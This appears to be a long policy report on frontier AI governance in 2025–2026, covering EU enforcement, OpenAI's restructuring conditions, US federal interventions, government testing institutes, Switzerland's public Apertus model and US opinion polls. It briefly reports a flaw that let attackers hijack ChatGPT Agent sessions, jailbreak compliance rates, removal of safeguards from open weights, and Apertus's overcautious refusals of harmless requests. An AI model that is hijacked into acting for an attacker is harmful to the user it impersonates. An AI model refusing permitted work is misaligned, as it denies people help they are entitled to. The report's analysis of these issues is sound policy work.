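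The companies may also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct that predates its power to fine, even though the underlying duties had applied since 2025. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, three weeks before that power took effect, and at least three of Anthropic's four incidents happened even earlier.

The Commission's decision will matter well beyond these cases. The EU's rules will miss much of the danger from internal deployment if the exemption covers everything that happens before a release, while a very narrow exemption could require the same paperwork for ordinary experiments as for products. A sensible exemption would depend on whether a test could harm outsiders, but the Act doesn't explicitly use that criterion.

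### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California gained more oversight of OpenAI's safety decisions than any of these laws provides, without using an AI statute. OpenAI began as a charity, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so it needed both officials to accept its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. On 28 October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced that they would not oppose the plan, subject to conditions.

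The most unusual condition is that, on questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a model because a delay would hurt the share price would violate this condition.

These conditions also give the Safety and Security Committee its power to halt a release and to order safeguards. Its chair can attend the business's board meetings and see the information the directors receive. OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

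OpenAI has put the structure in place, but there is no public evidence that the committee has used its power to stop a model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited its own alignment tests. The committee may have influenced that decision or only watched management make it. A director's motives are also very hard to prove, because almost any commercial decision can be described as serving the mission.

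These conditions would be difficult to copy. The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities and OpenAI wanted them to let its restructuring proceed. Google, Meta and Anthropic never had to convert a charity into a business, so no state official has had the same chance to negotiate with them. Even with OpenAI, the attorneys general lost most of their leverage once the restructuring was complete. They can still threaten to sue, but they would first need to know that the company had broken its commitments.

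### The federal interventions of June 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, under which officials were to create a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and, as Wilson Sonsini noted, gave the Treasury, the Department of War, the National Security Agency and others a larger role in dealing with AI risks.

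Later in June the administration went beyond voluntary measures when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Goldstein wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the department cited national security concerns but did not define them. Such an order restricts far more than ordinary exports, because foreign nationals include many people who live and work in the United States. A company that can't reliably check its users' nationality may have to withdraw the model from nearly everyone.

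The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The request had no legal force, but the order to Anthropic showed what the government might do to a company that refused. ARI called the two actions together "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". A licensing statute would normally specify who must apply, what they have to prove, how long officials can take and where to appeal, but developers had no such rules in June.

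These interventions had the clearest immediate effect of any measure so far, because they changed who could use particular models. Their effect on safety is unknown. When the Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed a danger, the department had overestimated one, or the politics had changed. Such actions also do little to improve practices if other developers don't know what to avoid.

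The review framework that followed was not much clearer. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the arrangement, including which models it covers and the thresholds it uses. Smaller AI companies were unhappy because they might one day cross a threshold they had never seen, while their largest competitors knew what it was. Keeping a particular security test secret can be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass it, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models the government reviews.

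### The White House Accord

After the summer's security incidents, the administration turned to another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, the heads of AI companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

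The accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, among them evaluation by outsiders and supervision by an independent board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described reviews of internal controls and internal risk reviews, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). A company could do all of this thoroughly or barely at all. An outside evaluator might have access similar to an employee's for months, or just a week with a chatbot. An independent board might have the power to stop a release, or only receive a presentation afterwards.

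There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". They have some reason to do so, since a disaster at one company could bring regulation on all of them. But a company that publicly accuses a competitor invites scrutiny of its own record, and it usually can't see what the competitor is doing internally.

The signatories and the administration disagreed about how much the accord settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, which leaves Congress free to go further, but a bill to make government review mandatory failed to pass the Senate that day.

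Within two months Anthropic and OpenAI had announced terms for embedded evaluators. Both companies had promised such access before they signed the accord, so it should not be credited for this. Meta and xAI would provide a better test because they had made weaker commitments. A detailed outside assessment of either one would be some evidence that the accord had changed behaviour. Nvidia is known mainly for selling the chips that the others use, so board oversight of its own models would address only a small part of its influence on AI.

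### What government testers can compel

The US and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models. Neither can force a company to hand one over.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). It focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI can report a dangerous result to the company and to other officials, but it has no power of its own to demand changes or delay a launch. The Commerce Department has other powers, which it used on Anthropic in June, so a company may take CAISI's advice more seriously than its agreement requires.

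Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also depends on companies' cooperation. It has a large technical staff and tests models for several of the same dangers, often before release. It has no statutory right to access a company's models or internal records, or to receive a response from the company.

Voluntary testing has nevertheless led to security fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Combined with another attack, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses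 in its safeguards against biological misuse. This is better evidence of an effect than any yet available for the state laws, although it comes from the company that made the fixes.

They are also easy cases. OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix a flaw that exposed its customers, and the repair took a day. If a tester concluded that a company should delay its most profitable model by three months, the company could still release it on schedule. Hatheway argues that a model review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. That undervalues the technical help, but it is right about cases in which safety and profit conflict.

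Both institutes are publicly funded but, like METR, still have to keep the companies' goodwill. A legal right to test would remove that need. The EU's AI Office has such a right and can fine a company that refuses, though it would need enough skilled staff to use the access well.

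## Arguments for publicly owned AI, and the public systems built so far

Evaluators, regulators and courts try to influence private companies' decisions, while advocates of public AI want public bodies to control some of the technology. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper backed by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the policy group Open Future, defines public AI as systems with transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to the main components and a clear public purpose.

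People often use "publicly owned AI" to mean any of four policies, without distinguishing between them. A government can provide computing power and data for others to use. Public institutions can build models. The state can regulate private AI companies as it does railways or electricity suppliers, or it can own part or all of them. Public computing and public models would create an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, but would affect OpenAI and Anthropic only if enough customers might switch. Utility-style regulation and state ownership would act on the companies directly, but would also give officials more power.

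### Public computers and data

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and some of the companies that rent out these chips also build models. Sieker and colleagues divide AI into three layers (computing power, data and models) and worry that a few technology companies dominate both the computing power and the most advanced models. They want governments to guarantee computing time to fully open projects, which publish their training data, code and weights. They also want public bodies to create high-quality datasets for everyone, with rules to stop companies from simply extracting the value.

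The United States and the European Union have public computers of this kind. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation run supercomputing programmes for research and rely heavily on private contractors. The EU's AI Factories offer computing power through partnerships between governments and companies. Both supply computing for other people's projects. One machine can serve many users, so it doesn't matter much if some of their projects fail. However, the public gets a model only if a user builds one and publishes it.

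A foreign company may also end up with much of the benefit. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Silo, a Finnish AI company that used Finnish and EU supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Canada is investing C$2 billion over five years in computing for AI, and OpenAI is among the companies hoping for a share. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders ask in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) whether the programme is "just a passthrough to investment in American Big Tech". Governments could reduce this risk by giving free computing only to projects that publish their models. A buyer could still hire the staff, but it couldn't take back a model that people had already downloaded.

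### Models built by public institutions

Sanders and Schneier want Canada to go further and have its universities and public agencies build and run a national model. It could, for example, tutor children from provincial curriculums or match job seekers to government programmes. Their main argument is that a public model would let democratic bodies openly decide questions that companies now settle in private, such as how to treat copyrighted work, how to reduce bias and which uses in policing or medicine to allow.

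Sanders and Schneier illustrate this with a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company refused. Sanders and Schneier think the public should have a say in how to handle such cases. A commenter on their essay asked whether a nationalised chatbot would mean that the state was secretly watching every resident. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because a public operator that belonged to the same government as the police would need much stronger privacy rules than a private one.

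Tan and colleagues worry, more practically, that governments keep paying for models that people don't use. They blame bureaucracy, a lack of risk capital and product skills, and nervousness about copyright. Consumers also tend to stay with the market leader. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% even in France.

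Their solution is a Public AI Company modelled on Airbus, which European governments created because their national aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom would pool their existing laboratories, computers and experts to train models together and sell access through one service. Each country's member organisation would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. The company would start with about four laboratories and build demand for existing open models before training an expensive one of its own.

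Airbus is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, but a large training run is harder to divide among countries than an aircraft. Britain could make the wings and Germany the fuselage, whereas the thousands of chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. Tan and colleagues suggest that countries could specialise in different stages, such as training, evaluation or deployment, though they acknowledge that political interference is a risk. Each government would probably want the most prestigious stage for itself.

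Hiring is another problem. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, argues that public AI would give government a more affordable, mission-driven staff who could also judge contractors' proposals better. Some experts would certainly accept less money for public work, but the people who can train a frontier model are among the most sought-after employees in the world, and a government that counts on paying them less is likely to lose many of them.

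### Regulating AI companies like utilities

The Vanderbilt group counts utility-style regulation as part of public AI, although the companies would remain privately owned. The first of its two main rules, structural separation, would stop a company that dominates one layer from competing in another, much as a law might stop a railway from owning a coal mine and overcharging competing mines for transport. The second, non-discrimination, would require providers of essential computing or models to serve all customers on equal terms.

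Separation would reduce conflicts of interest such as Amazon's in the Fable case. If Amazon had only supplied computing, analysts would have had less reason to ask whether competition motivated it.

The comparison with utilities has limits. Unlike a water company, which has to stay near its customers, an AI company can serve them from abroad, and foreign competitors could ignore rules that slowed American firms. Frontier AI is also hard to describe as a settled monopoly while several companies compete fiercely for customers and staff.

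A strict duty to serve everyone equally could also conflict with safety. A developer might reasonably offer a model with dangerous hacking capabilities only to people who defend networks, which such a duty would forbid unless the law made an exception. Utility rules are better suited to preventing unfair prices and exclusion than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### State stakes and nationalisation

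On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026) described a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was not taking part. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026) reported support for the idea from both left and right. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) cited a July report in the Financial Times that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds.

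A 5% stake could bring the government a lot of money, some of which might go to citizens. But it would give the government little control, especially at a company like Anthropic, whose ordinary shares carry almost no influence. A government that wanted a say over safety would do better to ask for a special share like the one Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds, with narrow, published powers.

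Owning ordinary shares could make the government a weaker regulator. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and the public owns 5%, worth $50 billion. If officials block a dangerous model and the company loses a tenth of its value, the public fund loses $5 billion. Ministers might still block the model, but they would have to explain the loss. American bank supervisors became more lenient when their state's economy was struggling, even though they had no shares in the banks.

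Some writers want the state to take over AI companies completely. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. Nationalisation would remove the investor pressure that helped undo the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had sought public funding before it turned to investors, and that in a better-run country it "would be a public sector project".

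Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. That history is a fair warning, but it doesn't show whether AI is like the earlier technologies. Ackerman's comparison also has a gap, since governments have built nearly all the world's weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who wants government control because AI could be a weapon has to explain why a president would use it more carefully than a company would.

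### How public the existing systems are

Sieker and colleagues rank AI projects on a "gradient of publicness", considering who can use a system, what purpose it serves and who controls it.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company shares open components | PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI |
| 2 | A company runs a platform that also serves public goals | Hugging Face's site for sharing models |
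| 3 | Government funds the computers | EU AI Factories |
| 4 | Public funding or a nonprofit provides data or tools for everyone | Common Voice, a Mozilla dataset |
| 5 | A fully open model that relies on commercial computing | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| 6 | Public data, model and computers | Spain's Alia |

The gradient is useful because it lets a government improve a project without owning everything. Moving a level 5 model onto a public computer, for example, would make it more independent of cloud companies. But the levels don't measure quality or use, and a level 6 model that nobody runs is less useful to the public than a popular level 2 website. Even a level 6 model can depend on outside companies. Switzerland's Apertus, which seems to belong at that level, relies on more than 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia.

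### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus is one of the best-documented public models. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and researchers from other institutions. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data was not in English. The later stage, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions, used data in 149 languages.

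The team was unusually strict about data. It used only openly available material. If a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what they may collect, excluded AI crawlers in January 2025, the team removed the site's pages, even from copies that others had made years earlier. It also filtered out personal information and used a training method that discourages a model from reciting its sources. The method worked even on passages that the model had been trained on 128 times.

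The training took place on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The larger model used up to 4,096 of them at once and needed roughly 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The chips used an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, all from hydropower, and water from Lake Lugano cooled them.

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced it on a service where anyone can try it. Apertus 1.5 accepts images and sound as well as text, handles documents four times as long as before, and can reason before it answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, explain that the team saved computing by training the earlier models further, the larger on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion. The main runs took about 2 million GPU-hours, and CSCS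 set aside 9 million for the whole project and some related work.

Alps has other users. For about two weeks in the middle of the Apertus project, unrelated work needed the entire machine by day, so the Apertus team trained at night and at weekends.

The cost is hard to state in money because the largest contribution was computer time. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research models, and the ETH Board, which oversees the institutes, also provided funding. At an assumed $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, 10 million hours would be worth $20 million to $40 million, not including salaries.

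Sanders and Schneier take this small budget as evidence that useful AI doesn't require enormous spending. They are right about many uses, but Apertus was cheap partly because it drew on earlier work, and repeating what others have discovered is usually much cheaper than advancing the frontier. For example, Apertus's training software builds on Nvidia's, and its design includes techniques from Meta's Llama models.

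### How well Apertus performs

Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus 1.5 against several other models. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with every model's optional reasoning mode turned off. EuroLLM comes from a European research consortium. OLMo is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models, which users can download, but without the full training data.

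| Test | Apertus 1.0, 70B | Apertus 1.5, 70B | EuroLLM, 22B | OLMo 3.1, 32B | Gemma 4, 31B | Qwen3.5, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
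| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved on all of these tests in a year, and it now follows instructions almost as well as the best models in the table. It is much weaker in science, where guessing would score about 25%. Gemma and Qwen have fewer than half as many parameters but score higher than Apertus on every test, including the one about Switzerland. Google and Alibaba both have stronger models than these, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the table shows.

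Some people who work with Apertus attribute part of its weakness to its principles. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that truly open developers can't use some data, which affects performance. But OLMo, built by a nonprofit that published everything, solved 78.8% of the problems from a hard 2025 mathematics contest with reasoning turned on, while Apertus solved 21.7%. This suggests that openness explains only part of Apertus's weakness, although the two projects had different aims and Apertus devoted far more of its data to languages other than English.

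The Swiss team also reports faults. On short factual questions, the larger Apertus 1.5 gave invented or wrong answers 59.6% of the time, compared with 54.0% for its predecessor, though it is much better at admitting ignorance when asked about things that don't exist. Safety training also made it overcautious. On a test of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, its refusals rose from 2.9% to 67.6%, though Xu and colleagues note that some of those requests deserve a refusal.

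### Who uses it

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of regular use, because someone can download a model and never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions.

The canton of Ticino, the clearest example of what a public model can offer, is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most because it needs accurate translations of personal papers in several languages and can't casually send those papers to a foreign company. Artificialy, an AI firm in Ticino, told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages.

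AI Singapore chose Apertus as the base for one version of its Southeast Asian model, SEA-LION, because researchers could find out exactly what was in the training data. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how Bajour, a Basel news outlet, uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. EPFL researchers have also used Apertus for an open framework for medical models.

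Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers citizens' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 clearly better than its predecessor but still too likely to make claims its sources didn't support. By September, Liip had not used Apertus in any client's project. Liip blamed some errors on the surrounding software, such as a search system that had picked an outdated population figure. A public body that pays only for a model may therefore get a disappointing service.

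Commercial companies have an advantage here because they learn from millions of conversations. Apertus is starting to get some of this information from users of Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss company Proton. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that Lumo users can volunteer feedback for the Apertus research team.

### What a frontier model would cost a public budget

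Tan and colleagues put a typical public investment in a new model at $30 million and the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion:

$2,000 million ÷ $30 million ≈ 67.

A government could therefore pay for about 67 ordinary public models, at $30 million each, with the $2 billion price of one frontier model. Pooling budgets of that size wouldn't close the gap, since $30 million from each of the ten countries that Tan and colleagues name would total $300 million, or 15% of the price. The plan looks more realistic if countries pool the money they now spend on data centres. Four data centre budgets of roughly $500 million each would match the $2 billion, and the countries could use the machines for more than one model.

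These prices date from August 2025, and a frontier model probably costs more now. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act gives another indication of scale, since its top tier is for companies with at least US$10 billion in AI spending. Canada's C$2 billion over five years is C$400 million a year, and at that rate it would take more than 25 years to spend US$10 billion.

Computing can be compared without any prices. Training the larger Apertus 1.0 took about 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat of the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. If the work could spread perfectly across all 10,752 chips in Alps, a model at California's threshold would take

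(10²⁶ ÷ 6.74 × 10²⁴) × 90 days × (4,096 ÷ 10,752) ≈ 509 days.

Switzerland would have to devote one of the world's largest public supercomputers to a single model for about 17 months, and no other scientists could use it during that time. By then the leading companies would have moved on to newer models. Lavrovsky acknowledges that people already argue about the share of public computing that Apertus receives.

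### Whether a public model has to reach the frontier

Advocates of public AI disagree about how close public models need to come to the frontier. Sanders and Schneier think a model one or two years behind the leaders is good enough for the vast majority of uses. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, told EPFL that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". SATW's *Compliant by design* adds that the project trains specialists, because few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model. Sieker and colleagues, however, want at least one fully open model, which they call a capstone, to come close to the state of the art.

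Whether a public model needs to be a frontier model depends on its use. Ticino's translations don't require one, and neither does much research on how models work. Apertus is especially valuable for that research because its team has published versions from different points in its training. Researchers can use them to find out when an unwanted behavior developed, which they can't normally do with ChatGPT.

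Privacy alone is a weaker reason for a government to build its own model. An office that wants to keep documents on its own computers can download Gemma or Qwen, which are more capable and cost it nothing to develop. The office would depend on Google or Alibaba to keep releasing new versions, and it couldn't check whether the training data was lawful or contained something harmful. Those risks may justify a modest public budget as insurance, but they would hardly justify spending billions.

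To restrain the leading companies, a public model needs to be close to the frontier. Customers who want the best programming assistant won't switch from OpenAI or Anthropic to Apertus over a safety decision they dislike. A government defending its networks against attackers who use the latest AI would also depend on those companies. The lag matters more as progress speeds up. An engineer at Artificialy estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a two-year lag now equals about four years of progress at the old rate.

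Public open-weight models would create a new safety problem if they reached the frontier. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model by training it further, so the Apertus team also tests versions with the refusals removed. Xu and colleagues write that the models' limited ability is the main protection against malicious use, more than their training to refuse. In a test that combined direct harmful requests with well-known tricks, the larger Apertus 1.5 complied 29.1% of the time.

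That is tolerable for a model that isn't much help to an attacker. A fully open model with the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra would be much more dangerous, and its makers couldn't recall it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* strongly advises users to install new weights every six months, partly so that requests to delete personal data take effect, but nobody can make them. A public body that reached the frontier might have to keep its weights private, which would remove much of the transparency that made public AI attractive.

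### Whether public owners would decide better

Apertus offers some evidence that a public developer behaves differently from a company. Its team did three things that a company about to sell shares would have had good reasons to avoid: it retroactively honored websites' opt-outs, published the charter of values it trained the models to follow, and reported results that made the new version look worse than the old one.

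The Swiss team also had an easier job than the managers of a frontier company, because it has no investors to satisfy and a month's delay would do Switzerland very little harm. The team says a single serious risk could block a release, but apparently neither version has posed one. A government that had spent $2 billion on a model and promised voters results before an election would be under pressure to release it that the Swiss team has never faced.

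Publishing a charter doesn't give the public control over it. Citizens can read the values behind Apertus and object to them, which is more than many companies allow, but voters can't remove the researchers who lead the project. Some distance from voters is probably useful, because if ministers chose a chatbot's values directly, each new government could change how the chatbot answered questions about that government's record.

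The state's gain in power would depend greatly on the form of ownership. A university that publishes a model gives ministers little new power, because anyone can inspect the model, alter it or use another one. A nationalised OpenAI would put some of the world's most capable AI under the same officials who run the police and the armed forces. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to issue an order that members of Congress could question. If the government had owned Anthropic, officials could have made the same decision in a private meeting.

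A state-owned developer would need outside evaluators as much as a private one does, and it might be harder to evaluate. CAISI would be testing its own government's product, and officials could classify an embarrassing result on national security grounds. An Airbus-style company owned by several governments would have some protection against this, because no single government could easily hide a problem from the others. But its owners would be slower to agree to stop a release, unless the founding treaty let any one member stop it.

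## Opinion polls and citizens' deliberation

Most plans for outside governance assume that the public wants more control over AI companies. Opinion polls can test this cheaply, but respondents usually answer each question in a few seconds. In citizens' deliberation, a sample of the public learns about a problem, discusses it and tries to agree on advice.

### What Americans think of AI

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival.

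In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question and got 3%.

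| Poll (2026) | Sample of US adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, September | National poll | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | Harm 55%, good 34% |
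| Bentley-Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good, with a middle answer | Harm nearly 40%, good 9% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited, with a middle answer | Concerned 52%, excited 9%, middle answer 37% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | Extremely bad 17%, extremely good 2% |

Roser's conclusion from the survival question, that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity, goes slightly beyond the answers, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. More respondents worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

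The September polls followed months of news about rogue agents, and AP-NORC began interviewing on the day Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach. This news could have raised the figures temporarily. But the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, so the summer's incidents don't seem to have changed many minds on that question.

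It is less clear whether these opinions will affect elections, because voters who want stricter control have no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

### How wording changes the answers

Poll results on AI differ a lot depending on whether respondents can choose a neutral answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, a third of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, and 55% expected more harm. In the Bentley-Gallup poll, which offered a neutral answer, only 9% expected more good and, according to Semafor, nearly four in ten expected more harm. The questions were not identical, since Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, but many Americans evidently have no firm view and will lean one way if a pollster makes them choose.

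Support for a halt depends even more on which alternatives a poll offers. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause in its development until developers had proved it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who say yes to a pause probably want more caution and would accept something milder.

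Pollsters can also ask people to choose between two things they want. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation. When Quinnipiac asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of innovation mattered more, 81% chose safety and 14% chose innovation (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026).

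American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness almost equal overall, often in the same people. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited, and people in Europe and North America to be nervous. Two other surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other in September. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found more optimism than concern, while Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality. Both findings can be true, because someone may like AI in general and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

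### Testing, blocking and the final say

Americans strongly support outside testing. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Of these, 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful models and 81% supported letting the government block a system that posed a risk, with little difference between the parties. Quinnipiac's result is more persuasive because its question mentioned a drawback. In that poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

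Congress can't use these polls to choose between plans. Verasight asked about blocking a system "found to pose a risk", but almost any powerful model poses some risk, and the competing bills differ mainly over how serious the risk must be, who decides and how quickly a court gets involved. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) at least made voters choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, but the institute is an advocacy group and it chose the alternatives.

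Few people trust AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in their leaders, and only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public. Asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. But when Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, only 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while more than half chose neither.

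People who would give the government the final say may still expect it to do the job badly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that majorities across age groups and education levels shared this doubt. A campaign memo from Public Citizen (2026) says that, by more than three to one, voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people most wanted international scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI should develop, followed by national regulators, independent scientific bodies and then technology companies. Most of these answers would fit an arrangement in which independent experts test models and the government can act on the results.

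### Public ownership

Verasight also tested whether naming Senator Bernie Sanders changed support for his proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A randomly chosen half of respondents saw his name. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it, a difference that chance alone could produce with roughly 845 people in each half. The drop among Republicans was larger, from 59% to 48%, but it comes from a smaller group.

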